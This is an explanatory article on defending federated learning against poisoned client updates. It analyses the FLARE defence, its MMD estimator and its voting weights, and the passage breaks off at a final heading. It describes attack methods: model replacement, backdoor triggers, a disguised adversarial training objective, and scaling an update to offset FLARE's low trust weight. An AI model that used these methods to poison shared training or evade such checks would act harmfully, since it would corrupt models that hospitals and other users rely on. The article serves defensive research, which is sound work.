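# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by comparing model outputs with maximum mean discrepancy

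## Federated learning and the problem of poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which runs the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phone data in mind, including the photos people take and everything they type, even passwords. *FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a defence for such systems, lists next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard and credit-risk control at WeBank among the uses of federated learning, and cites American health-privacy law as a reason hospitals might want it.

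Because clients keep their data private, the server cannot check how they produce the updates it combines into its model. A malicious client can therefore send a poisoned update, which is designed to do harm, and the server must distinguish it from the updates of honest clients.

### One round of training

Training goes in rounds. Suppose that n clients take part in a round, and write θ for the parameters of the global model, the long list of numbers that fixes how it behaves. Then:

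1. The server sends θ to the n clients.
2. Client i starts from θ and trains on its private data, which turns θ into a local model w_i.
3. The client sends back its update, δ_i = w_i − θ.
4. The server combines the n updates into a new global model, and the next round begins.

For the last step McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, still the standard method:

θ ← θ + a_1 δ_1 + a_2 δ_2 + … + a_n δ_n

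Here a_i is client i's share of the round's training examples, so the weights add up to one and a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. The formula is the same whether or not δ_i came from honest training.

Averaging gives little protection against a bad update, because a client can send any numbers it likes. With ten equal clients, each update has a weight of one tenth. An attacker who wants to replace the global model θ with another model w* can send 10(w* − θ). The factor of ten cancels the weight, so the server ends up with w* plus a tenth of the sum of the honest updates. Late in training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the result is close to w*. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. In their experiments, one attacker selected for one round was enough to make the global model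 give the attacker's intended output on 100% of the chosen inputs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough for a 50% success rate, while attackers who could only tamper with training data needed 400.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the one-round replacement as less realistic than a slower attack in which malicious clients send poisoned updates over many rounds. If only one client carries out the slower attack, later honest training may erase its effect.

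### Kinds of poisoning

An untargeted attack aims to lower the global model's overall accuracy. One way is to estimate the direction in which honest training would move the parameters and send an update in the opposite direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the longer journal version of *FLARE*, tested such attacks with three malicious clients out of ten. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images, plain averaging reached about 92% accuracy without an attack and 59% with one. On a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer, accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, not far above the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight tissue types.

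NIST (2025), the American standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects damage on that scale. It adds that in federated learning, an attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the clients to cause it.

Backdoor attacks are the harder case, because the attacker wants the model to err only on chosen inputs and behave normally on the rest. Wang and colleagues describe several hospitals that jointly train a detector for tumour tissue. Over the training rounds, one malicious participant submits updates that train the shared model to classify tumour tissue as normal. If the attacker limits this error to slides with a particular feature, the detector will pass the hospitals' routine tests and still miss those tumours.

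A trigger marks the inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and backdoors differ in where the trigger comes from. In a trojan backdoor, the attacker adds it, for instance by stamping a small patch of pixels onto training images. The model learns to link the patch with the attacker's label, and the attacker must stamp the same patch onto any image that is to be misclassified later. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a feature that the image already has. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the attacker labels striped clothing as "sweater", and the trained model then classifies any striped garment as a sweater. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors more powerful because nobody has to alter the image when the model is in use. Their example is a car's road-sign reader that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign, which doesn't require the attacker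 to have access to the car's camera.

The two overlap somewhat. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the attacker uses an image-editing model to put realistic black sunglasses on people in the training photographs. The trigger is artificial during training, but real sunglasses would present the same feature. *XMAM* (2022) adds the edge-case backdoor, in which the attacker mislabels inputs that rarely occur in anyone's dataset.

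Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the global model labels as the attacker wants. Experimenters can compute this rate because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A server under real attack doesn't know the trigger, so it can't use the rate to check whether the global model has a backdoor.

How long a backdoor lasts is less settled than whether one can be planted. According to NIST, most backdoors disappear from the global model unless the compromised clients keep taking part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that theirs lasted for many rounds, and argue that even a temporary security hole can be dangerous. The real-world poisoning cases NIST documents targeted a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-classification service, and none involved federated learning. NIST attributes the rarity of real cases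 to the attacker's need for control over training. This offers little reassurance for federated learning, because every client controls its own part of the training by design.

### Why the obvious checks fail

The server cannot see the clients' data, because federated learning is designed to keep that data from it. In some deployments it cannot see individual updates either. Because a model update can itself leak information about the data behind it, these deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes attacks easier. Any defence that judges clients one by one needs a server that can see each update separately.

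Suppose it does. It could then test models on a set of correctly labelled examples. This works against untargeted attacks and poorly against backdoors, for a simple arithmetical reason: if one test image in a thousand has the trigger, a model that gets every such image wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point. Wang and colleagues' measurements on Fashion-MNIST show how little accuracy gives away. With one malicious client in ten and a semantic backdoor, the averaged model scored 91.5% on clean images, against 91.8% without any attack, while the attack success rate was 58.3%. (A second backdoor attack in the same experiments managed only 8.3% against plain averaging, so success is not automatic.)

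Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, examined a stricter version of the check, where the server tests each client's model separately. They also gave the server a second check, on whether an update lies unusually far from the others. Their attacker controlled one client in ten and wanted a particular picture of a sandal classified as a sneaker. The crude attack, with a scaled-up update as in the arithmetic above, succeeded, but both checks could have exposed it: the malicious local model was visibly less accurate than the global one, and its distances from the other updates followed a different pattern. So the attacker changed what it trained for. In the notation that Wang and colleagues use for this family of attacks, the malicious client looks for the update δ_mal that minimises

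L(D_mal) + λ L(D_train) + ρ ‖δ_mal − δ̄_ben‖

The first term is the model's error on the chosen inputs, measured against the labels the attacker wants. The second is its error on ordinary data, which must stay low to keep the model accurate. The third is the distance to the average honest update δ̄_ben, which the attacker must estimate. The constants λ and ρ set how much each kind of disguise matters. The update escaped detection in almost all rounds when the attacker used terms like these and alternated between training for the poisoning and training for the disguise.

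A model can be very close to the honest ones and still contain a backdoor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the very large number of parameters and to the irregular way in which a network's error depends on them. A simple example shows the effect of the number of parameters. Suppose a single unit takes an input with a million entries, each +1 or −1, multiplies each entry by its own weight, and adds up the results. If every weight changes by 0.001, up or down, the distance between the old and new weights is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 whatever the signs of the changes, but the effect on the output depends on those signs. If they are random, the output on a given input moves by about 1. If each change has the same sign as the matching entry of one particular input, the output on that input moves by 1,000, while the output on an unrelated input still moves by only about 1.

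Differences between honest clients' data make the comparison harder still. If each client's data were a random sample of the whole, a model's error on it would on average match the error over everyone's data. This is the IID case (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data is non-IID, meaning that their datasets differ in distribution, for example in which classes they contain. A cancer centre and a general hospital see different tissue, and two phone owners type different things. Their honest updates therefore point in different directions, and Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, name this spread as one of the main reasons poisoned updates are hard to spot.

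### Comparing what the models do

The server can examine the local models' behaviour directly instead of inferring it from their parameters. It can compute each local model as w_i = θ + δ_i and run it on a probe set, a small collection of m inputs that is the same for every model. Each model returns m output vectors, which may be its final class probabilities or the values in one of its inner layers. The server then measures the distance between every two models' sets of vectors, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, and gives little or no weight to models whose outputs are far from the rest. FLARE is the main system of this type, and most of its experiments use ten probe inputs. Older defences such as Krum, the coordinate-wise median and FLTrust compare the numbers in the updates without running the models.

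This approach depends on four assumptions, all of them disputed. One is that poisoning can be detected on clean inputs. The server doesn't know the trigger, so its probe set almost certainly lacks it, and a backdoored model by definition behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Wang and colleagues report that the inner-layer vectors of poisoned models still diverge from those of honest models across several datasets and network designs, even where the parameters are close.

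The method also requires honest clients to train models with similar outputs. If a hospital has unusual patients and its model's outputs differ from those of other clients' models, the server will treat its update as poisoned and lose information that no other client could supply.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes the update to pass it. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker did this to a distance check by adding a term to the training objective. In principle, an attacker could add another term that pulls the model's output vectors towards those of honest clients' models. The method is safe only if an attacker cannot do this while keeping the backdoor.

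The last assumption is an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients compared in a round are malicious. Without it, the honest clients become the outliers. Wang and colleagues explicitly adopt this limit, in line with earlier defences. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, doubt that defences can safely rely on either this assumption or the similarity of honest clients. They argue that existing defences, which typically compare clients with each other or with a global reference, fall short when data are non-IID or many clients are malicious, and they propose judging each update on its own.

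## Maximum mean discrepancy applied to model outputs

After running every local model on the probe set, the server has m output vectors for each client and can use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far one client's vectors are from another's. MMD transforms the vectors and measures the distance between the averages of the transformed vectors. The transformation turns differences in spread and shape into differences in average, which a comparison of the original averages would miss. For example, a model that outputs 0, 1 and 2 on three probes has the same average output as a model that outputs 1 every time.

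*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the theory of MMD as a way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. One of its examples is gene-activity data from two laboratories, which researchers should pool only if the laboratories' procedures left no systematic difference. FLARE instead uses MMD to rank each model's neighbours by distance, and some of the theory doesn't apply to that use.

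### The kernel and the distance

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. FLARE uses the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between vectors grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Vectors one bandwidth apart score 0.61, those two bandwidths apart score 0.14, and those three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

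Behind every kernel of this sort there is a map φ that sends each vector to a point in a larger space, where the score is an inner product: k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. For the Gaussian kernel that space has infinitely many dimensions, but nobody has to compute φ, because the kernel scores are enough. The average of φ(x) over a distribution P is the mean embedding of P, written μ_P. MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

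MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Squaring this and multiplying out leaves only kernel scores:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over these draws. The squared MMD is therefore the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q.

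The name comes from an equivalent definition. A function f that assigns a number to every vector has a mean under P and a mean under Q. Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest gap between these means over all functions f of limited size in the space of φ, and they prove that this gap equals the distance above. The function that reaches the largest gap, called the witness function, is proportional to the average similarity to P minus the average similarity to Q. It is high where P has more of its mass and low where Q has more, so an analyst can also use it to see which outputs account for the distance.

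An MMD of zero implies that P and Q are equal only for some kernels. If k is the plain inner product of x and y, then φ(x) = x and MMD is the distance between the means of P and Q. A polynomial kernel of degree two also captures variances, but it cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance whose tails differ in heaviness. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

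### Estimates from a few probes

The server doesn't know the distributions. It has m vectors a_1, …, a_m from one model and b_1, …, b_m from another. Write S_AA for the sum of the kernel scores over all m² pairs of a's (each vector's pairing with itself included), S_BB for the same sum over the b's, and S_AB for the sum over all m² pairs of an a with a b. One estimate of the squared MMD is then

biased = (S_AA + S_BB − 2 S_AB) / m²

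This is exactly the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, so it can never be negative. Statisticians call it biased because, for independent samples, it comes out too high on average. The reason is that S_AA and S_BB contain m self-comparisons each, and a self-comparison always scores 1. The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

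unbiased = (S_AA − m + S_BB − m) / (m(m − 1)) − 2 S_AB / m²

Neither costs much to compute. Ten clients with ten probes each produce 100 vectors, hence 4,950 different pairs to score.

For example, suppose three models each output a single number on three probes, and the bandwidth is 1. Model A outputs 0, 1, 2. Model B outputs 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, a slight shift. Model C outputs 2, 3, 4. The spacing is the same in all three, so their within-model sums are equal. Within each model, the outputs differ by 1, 1 and 2, which score 0.607, 0.607 and 0.135. Counting each pair twice and adding 1 for each of the three self-comparisons gives 5.697. The sum between A and B is 5.653, and the sum between A and C is 2.642.

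- From A to B, the biased estimate is (5.697 + 5.697 − 2 × 5.653) / 9 = 0.010, and the unbiased estimate is (2.697 + 2.697) / 6 − 2 × 5.653 / 9 = −0.357.
- From A to C, the biased estimate is 0.679 and the unbiased estimate 0.312.

An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself cannot. The estimate averages out to the true value over many samples, so if the true value is zero, any estimates above zero must be balanced by others below it. Gretton and colleagues note that negative values will occur.

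The −0.357 is too low to be ordinary scatter of that kind. It also reflects the fact that A and B answered the same three probes, so each of A's outputs has a near-copy among B's. These three matched pairs have a similarity of 0.98 each, which raises the average similarity between the models. The formula excludes self-comparisons, so the averages within each model get no corresponding increase. Even an exact copy of A gets −0.367. In general, an exact copy gets −(2/m)(1 − s), where s is the average similarity between a model's outputs on two different probes. The unbiased estimate assumes independent samples, which have no such matched pairs, so it is biased on a shared probe set.

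### The choice of bandwidth

The bandwidth determines which differences affect the MMD, and a bad choice can reverse the ranking. The table gives the biased squared MMD from model A at three bandwidths and also includes the constant model from the beginning of the section.

| Bandwidth | B (0.2, 1.2, 2.2) | C (2, 3, 4) | Constant (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.576 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.679 | 0.158 |
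| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.039 | 0.00003 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, C counts as closer to A than B does, because only near-exact matches score above zero. C happens to share the value 2 with A, while each of B's values is off by 0.2. At a bandwidth of 10, all the scores are close to 1, and the squared MMD shrinks to roughly the squared difference between the ordinary means, divided by σ². The constant model has the same mean as A, so it is A's nearest neighbour even though it gives the same answer to every probe.

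Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the two samples combined, a compromise between these extremes known as the median heuristic. They do not prove that it is the best choice, and they describe the choice of bandwidth as an open research question.

Applying the heuristic to each pair of models separately can distort a server's ranking of clients, because the bandwidth then differs between pairs. In the example, the median distance is 1 for A and B but 2 for A and C, and at a bandwidth of 2 the squared MMD between A and C drops from 0.679 to 0.528. The models that are furthest apart get the widest bandwidth, which makes them look closer. The server can avoid this by using one bandwidth for all pairs in the round, such as the median distance over all clients' vectors.

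The similarity scores also depend on the number of dimensions. FLARE compares vectors of 128 numbers. If each number varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, two such vectors would typically lie about 16 apart, and at a bandwidth of 1 their similarity would be about 10⁻⁵⁶. Every score except the self-comparisons would then be practically zero. The biased estimate would be 2/m for any two models whose outputs were not almost identical, so the server could not rank those pairs by distance. Wang and colleagues define the distance with a Gaussian kernel but give no bandwidth in that definition. Anyone who rebuilds FLARE from the formula therefore has to choose one, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

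Combining several kernels reduces the dependence on one value. *Adaptive Latent-Space Constraints in Personalized FL* (2025) does this in personalized federated learning, where each client keeps its own model. It adds a multi-kernel MMD penalty during training to keep the inner-layer vectors of different models from drifting too far apart.

### Answers that change places

MMD compares two sets of vectors regardless of their order. A model that outputs 2, 1, 0 on the three probes has the same set of outputs as A, so its biased squared MMD from A is exactly zero, even though the two models differ on two of the three probes.

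A paired distance compares two models' outputs on each probe. The simplest one averages the squared differences, ‖a_i − b_i‖², over the m probes. The distance from A is 0.04 for B, 2.67 for the reversed model and 4 for C. The reversed model's distance is much closer to C's than to B's, whereas under MMD the reversed model is closer to A than B is.

The biased estimate averages the changes φ(a_i) − φ(b_i) over the probes and then squares the length of the average, so changes in opposite directions cancel. A paired version squares the length of each change before averaging, which gives (2/m) Σ (1 − k(a_i, b_i)). This value is never smaller than the biased squared MMD. For the reversed model, the paired value is 1.15 and the MMD is 0.

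MMD ignores which input produced each output, so it could miss some poisoned updates. Suppose the probe set contains one picture of a sandal and one of a sneaker. If a poisoned model swaps the two output vectors exactly, MMD cannot detect the change. If the model only mistakes the sandal for a sneaker, the change is easier to detect, because the set then has two sneaker-like vectors and no sandal-like one.

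FLARE is less exposed to this problem than the example suggests. In most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, all ten probes come from a single class, so an honest model's ten vectors should be similar and swapping them makes little difference. If a model moved some of them towards another class, the set would change, and so would the MMD. With a mixed probe set, the server could get similar protection by computing MMD separately for each class and adding the results.

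Whether pairing is desirable depends on the purpose. *Adaptive Latent-Space Constraints in Personalized FL* deliberately moves away from paired constraints, in a setting where clients' data differ and their models are supposed to differ too. A paired distance counts every disagreement, including legitimate ones about ambiguous images. For a server looking for tampering, however, MMD discards useful information that is already available, namely which output vector belongs to which probe.

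### The formula printed for FLARE

Wang and colleagues present the following as the unbiased estimate of MMD:

printed = (S_AA − m + S_BB − m − 2 S_AB) / (m(m − 1))

FLARE's formula divides the sum S_AB by m(m − 1), although the sum includes all m² terms, so it gives too much weight to similarity between the models. Gretton and colleagues give an estimate for samples of equal size that uses this divisor throughout, but they omit the m matched terms, k(a_1, b_1) to k(a_m, b_m), from the sum, leaving m(m − 1) terms.

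The table shows what each formula gives in the example, always measured from A.

| Model | Biased | Unbiased | Matched terms left out | As printed for FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | 0 | −0.367 | 0 | −1 |
| B (0.2, 1.2, 2.2) | 0.010 | −0.357 | −0.005 | −0.985 |
| C (2, 3, 4) | 0.679 | 0.312 | 0.154 | 0.018 |
| Reversed (2, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.367 | −0.576 | −1 |

The printed values look odd but do no harm to a ranking. With a Gaussian kernel, a little algebra gives

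printed = (m × biased − 2) / (m − 1)

For a fixed number of probes, this is an increasing linear function of the biased estimate, so it puts the models in the same order. FLARE uses only this order, because it sorts each model's distances and picks the nearest neighbours.

The slip in the formula would matter to anyone using the MMD values themselves, for instance to set a fixed threshold or take a square root. With ten probes, the printed formula gives −0.22 for an exact copy and stays negative until the biased estimate reaches 0.2. Wang and colleagues chart each model's average MMD to the others on an axis that runs from 0 to 0.4. Either the averages for honest models were high enough to be positive under the printed formula, or the experiments used a different estimate. The journal version reprints the formula unchanged and links to the released code, which one would have to check to find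 out which estimate was used.

Correcting the formula so that the estimate is truly unbiased can change how models rank. At a bandwidth of 1, the biased estimate places the constant model closer to A (0.158) than a model that gives 0.9, 1.9, 2.9 (0.181). The unbiased estimate reverses the order, with −0.026 for the constant model and −0.186 for the other. It gives more weight to similarity within each set, which counts against a model whose outputs bunch together.

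Leaving out the matched terms, which compare two models' outputs on the same probe, is worse because agreement on a probe no longer counts. As the table shows, the reversed model then gets −0.576 and an exact copy of A gets 0, so a model that changed two of its three answers appears closer to A than the copy does. The biased estimate is the safest choice for a shared probe set because it is zero for an exact copy, never negative, and a true distance between the two sets of outputs.

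### Why the textbook test does not carry over

Wang and colleagues describe this step of FLARE as testing whether two models' output vectors follow the same distribution. A statistical test would calculate how large the MMD could become by chance if the distributions were equal, and report a difference if the observed value were larger. FLARE has no such cut-off, and a server that tried to add one would have problems.

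The theory of Gretton and colleagues requires that the vectors in each sample are independent draws from its distribution, and that the two samples are independent of each other. A shared probe set violates the second condition, because a_i and b_i are responses to the same input.

This dependence helps when measuring distance. Suppose the server ran two copies of one model on two separate sets of ten random probes, with a bandwidth at which the kernel value for two different outputs averages 0.6. The biased squared MMD would average (2/10) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08, purely because the inputs differ. On a shared probe set it would be exactly zero. Sharing probes cancels the chance differences between inputs, so any remaining distance comes from the models.

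The usual cut-offs, however, allow for chance differences that are no longer there, so they are too high. With few probes they can even be out of reach. The simplest of Gretton and colleagues' tests, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, declares a difference only if the biased MMD (the distance itself, not its square) reaches

√(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln 20))

With ten probes, this threshold is 1.54. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, so the test could never detect a difference between the models. Gretton and colleagues call this test conservative. On their data, with 25 tissue samples in each group, it missed the difference between healthy tissue and tumour in every repetition.

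One of their more sensitive tests pools the vectors from both samples, randomly reassigns them many times, and checks whether the observed distance is unusually large compared with the distances this produces. On a shared probe set, random reassignment breaks up the matched pairs, so it again overestimates how large a distance chance can produce. A paired version would keep each probe's two outputs together and only swap which model each belongs to. With ten probes there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do that, enough for a usable test.

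Even a valid test would only check whether two models' output distributions are the same, while the server needs to know whether an update is poisoned. Two honest clients who train on different data end up with different parameters, and their models' output distributions will almost never be exactly equal, so the hypothesis of equality is false before any attack. Gretton and colleagues prove that their tests are consistent, meaning that the chance of missing a fixed difference goes to zero as the samples grow. The smallest difference that their more sensitive test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many probes reveal a difference half as large. This sensitivity is useful in most applications, but here it means that with enough probes, the server would reject every pair of honest clients.

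The server can check whether one model lies much further from the others than they lie from each other. FLARE's ranking depends only on this comparison. A statistically significant difference does not establish that a model is poisoned, however many probes the server uses. The significance test may miss a poisoned model when there are few probes, and it flags every client when there are many.

### Ten vectors in 128 dimensions

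FLARE still has to detect relative size from little data in each comparison. Wang and colleagues say they chose MMD because ten vectors are too few to describe a distribution in 128 dimensions, and because traditional tests make strong assumptions about the distribution's form. The multivariate t-test, for example, needs an estimate of how all the coordinates vary together, but MMD does not. Ten vectors are too few for that estimate because they vary around their average in at most nine directions, which leaves no information about the other 119.

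MMD can miss the difference that matters. Gretton and colleagues show that no test is guaranteed to detect a difference at a fixed sample size without assumptions about what the difference looks like. In their construction, 100 points are drawn from a distribution P, and a second distribution Q picks one of those points at random. P and Q are very different, since Q can produce only 100 values. But ten draws from Q contain no repeats about 63% of the time, and in that case they are ten ordinary draws from P.

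Their experiments are more encouraging. In the tissue data, each group had 25 samples, with 12,600 measurements per sample. The reassignment test missed the difference between healthy tissue and tumour in only 1% of repetitions, while the t-test missed it every time. In another experiment, with two Gaussian distributions that differed in variance, MMD performed better as the number of dimensions grew.

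Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that the belief that these tests perform well in high dimensions rests on misconceptions. They propose that, for a fair comparison across dimensions, adding dimensions should not by itself make the two distributions easier to tell apart. They show that under this condition the tests' power, meaning their chance of detecting a difference that exists, falls polynomially as the dimension rises. The Gaussian experiment doesn't meet the condition, because the variance differs in every coordinate, so each added dimension provides more evidence of a difference.

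So the two findings are compatible, and which one applies to FLARE depends on how poisoning changes the output vectors. The high dimension does no harm if poisoning changes most of the 128 numbers, but if it changes only a few, ordinary variation in the rest can hide the change.

High dimension also limits the kinds of difference that MMD can detect. In the earlier example with 128 independent numbers per vector, nearly all pairs of vectors lie between 14 and 18 apart. With the bandwidth set to the median distance of about 16, nearly all kernel scores fall between 0.53 and 0.68. Over this range, the Gaussian curve is almost a straight line in the squared distance. If it were exactly straight, everything in the formula for squared MMD would cancel except the difference between the two ordinary means. MMD therefore does little more than compare averages, the method it was meant to improve on,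 and has difficulty detecting a change in the shape of the outputs that leaves their average the same. The effect should be weaker for real penultimate-layer vectors, because their coordinates vary together and they behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

Related statistics have similar limitations. According to *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), a well-known distance-based test for whether two high-dimensional vectors are related does no better than chance if the relation is nonlinear and the individual coordinates are uncorrelated. The paper calls the behaviour of such tests in high dimensions "still a pretty unexplored area".

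These results assume independent samples, so they apply only loosely when a server runs every model on the same probes. Sharing the inputs removes much of the noise that weakens tests on small samples. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues found FLARE effective with as few as seven probes in a test against one backdoor attack.

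## How FLARE scores and combines client models

FLARE is designed to detect attackers who keep the parameters of a poisoned update close to those of honest ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the vectors a poisoned model computes before its final output still differ from those of honest models.

Part of the FLARE paper's evidence is a plot of hidden vectors from ten local models in the tissue-image task, nine honest and one with a backdoor. Each model processed the same image, and its hidden vector was reduced to a point on a plane. The points for the nine honest models lay close together, and the point for the backdoored model lay apart from them. Two other images gave the same result.

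For each probe, FLARE compares the models' penultimate-layer representations, which are the 128 values in the layer just before the classification layer. The classification layer turns these values into ten class probabilities (eight for the tissue images). Models can differ in their hidden values even when their probabilities are nearly identical. For example, if one model scores the correct class 10 points above its only rival and another scores it 20 points above, the probabilities for that class are 0.99995 and 0.999999998, although the hidden vectors may be far apart.

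The 2022 conference paper and the journal version describe the same algorithm. Wang and colleagues published the journal version in the 2025 volume of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, though some listings date it 2024.

### From updates to votes

Before the first round, the server trains the global model on the probe set instead of starting from random parameters. Wang and colleagues say this speeds up training and that honest models are more likely to represent the probes similarly if they begin by classifying them correctly. Both benefits are uncertain in their set-up, where all ten probes come from one class, because a network can classify them all correctly by assigning every picture to that class. The paper reports no run without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

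Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The server runs every local model on the m probes, which gives a set R_i of m representations for each client.
2. It computes the MMD between R_i and R_j for every pair of clients. Ten clients make 45 pairs.
3. For each client, it sorts the other clients by distance and gives one vote to each of those in the nearest half. With ten clients, these are the nearest five of the other nine.
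4. It counts the votes c_i for each client and converts them into trust scores with the softmax function: S_i = exp(c_i/τ) / (exp(c_1/τ) + … + exp(c_n/τ)). The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the scores favour clients with many votes.
5. It updates the global model: θ ← θ + S_1 δ_1 + … + S_n δ_n.

The last step is federated averaging with each client weighted by its trust score S_i instead of its data share a_i, so having more data no longer gives a client more weight. The server derives all the votes from the distances, so the clients take no part in the voting.

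The pseudocode differs slightly from the written description. To find a client's neighbours, it sorts all n clients, including that client. If each client comes first in its own list, it votes for itself and only four others instead of five, which can change the scores. The self-votes themselves have no effect, because adding one vote to every count multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor. The examples below follow the written description.

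Wang and colleagues reject the simpler method of scoring each client by its average MMD to all the others, because attackers who work together can lower their averages by sending models with nearly identical representations. Suppose four of ten clients are attackers with identical representations, and honest models have an MMD of 0.2 to each other and 0.3 to the attackers. An honest client's average is (5 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3) / 9 = 0.24, and an attacker's is (3 × 0 + 6 × 0.3) / 9 = 0.20, so the attackers look more typical than the honest clients.

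Voting ranks the honest clients above the attackers in this example. Each honest client has five honest neighbours at a distance of 0.2 and gives them all its votes. An attacker therefore gets only three votes, all from other attackers, while every honest client gets at least five. If a fifth attacker replaced an honest client, each remaining honest client would have only four honest neighbours and would have to give its last vote to an attacker. The algorithm therefore relies on the assumption that most clients are honest.

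### From votes to weights

Suppose nine honest clients get 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2 votes, and one attacker gets none. The table shows each client's share of the new update at three temperatures. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 1.

| Client | Votes | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest client | 8 | 47.0% | 27.8% | 18.4% |
| Two honest clients, each | 7 | 17.3% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
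| Two honest clients, each | 6 | 6.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Two honest clients, each | 5 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| One honest client | 4 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| One honest client | 2 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Attacker | 0 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker's weight is negligible, but three honest clients receive 82% of the total weight because each extra vote multiplies a client's weight by e, about 2.7. If the honest updates differ by independent random errors of equal size, this weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over three or four clients. A higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly but also increases the attacker's share.

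Much of the inequality among honest clients may be due to chance. If each client cast its five votes for other clients at random, the vote counts would still vary around their mean of 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A client one standard deviation above the mean would have about 20 times the weight of a client one standard deviation below it. Because the votes depend only on the order of the distances, this can happen even when the distances between honest models are almost equal.

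The concentration appears to reduce accuracy. Without any attack, FLARE scored 0.2 percentage points below plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST and 0.6 points below on the tissue images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FLARE scored 67.0%, compared with 69.6% for plain averaging and 55.2% for Krum, which keeps only one client's update.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, FLARE's accuracy was 2.3 and 2.8 points below that of plain averaging under two backdoor attacks, and 2.6 points below with no malicious client. Since the gap was similar without an attack, the uneven weighting of honest clients is a more likely cause than the one Wang and colleagues give for such losses, which is that FLARE discards the useful knowledge in the malicious client's update along with the poison.

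The concentration gets worse with more clients per round if the temperature stays at 1. With 50 clients, each client votes for 25 others, and if the votes were random, the number each client receives would have a standard deviation of 3.5. A client with three more votes than the runner-up gets 20 times the runner-up's weight, so the new global model may be close to that one client's local model. Raising the temperature in proportion to the number of clients would counter this. Wang and colleagues tested systems of up to 80 clients, but for the larger systems they report only the attack success rate, which would not reveal the loss from relying so heavily on one client.

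Another weakness is that the weights never reach zero. The attacker's weight in the example is 1/6,341, and FLARE's algorithm sets no limit on the size of an update. If the attacker multiplies its update by 6,341, the update has the same effect on the global model as if its weight were 1. Model replacement uses the same arithmetic with a smaller factor. Enlarging the update probably makes the model's representations more unusual, but the attacker already has no votes, so its vote count cannot fall further.

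The attacker can't predict the exact factor because it depends on the other clients' votes. This makes it harder to plant a precise backdoor, but it hinders an untargeted attack much less, since that attack only has to ruin the model. The server can prevent both attacks by capping the size of updates or discarding clients with very low scores.

### What counts as detection

FLARE reduces the weight of suspicious clients without classifying any of them as malicious. In one experiment, however, Wang and colleagues report whether FLARE detected the attacker in each round, counting the attacker as detected if its trust score was below average.

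This criterion is loose. Trust scores add up to 1, so the average over ten clients is always 0.1. In the example, only the three clients with seven or eight votes exceed that average, so the rule flags the attacker and six of the nine honest clients. This happens because the softmax function gives a few clients very high scores, which pushes most of the others below the average. The same rule applied to the vote counts, which always average five, would flag the attacker and two honest clients.

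The experiment used an adaptive attacker, who counted as detected in all but two rounds. If the votes were always spread as in the example, a randomly chosen client would count as detected in 70% of rounds. Wang and colleagues don't report how often honest clients met the criterion, so readers cannot tell from the detection result how well FLARE separates attackers from honest clients.

### What the two propositions prove

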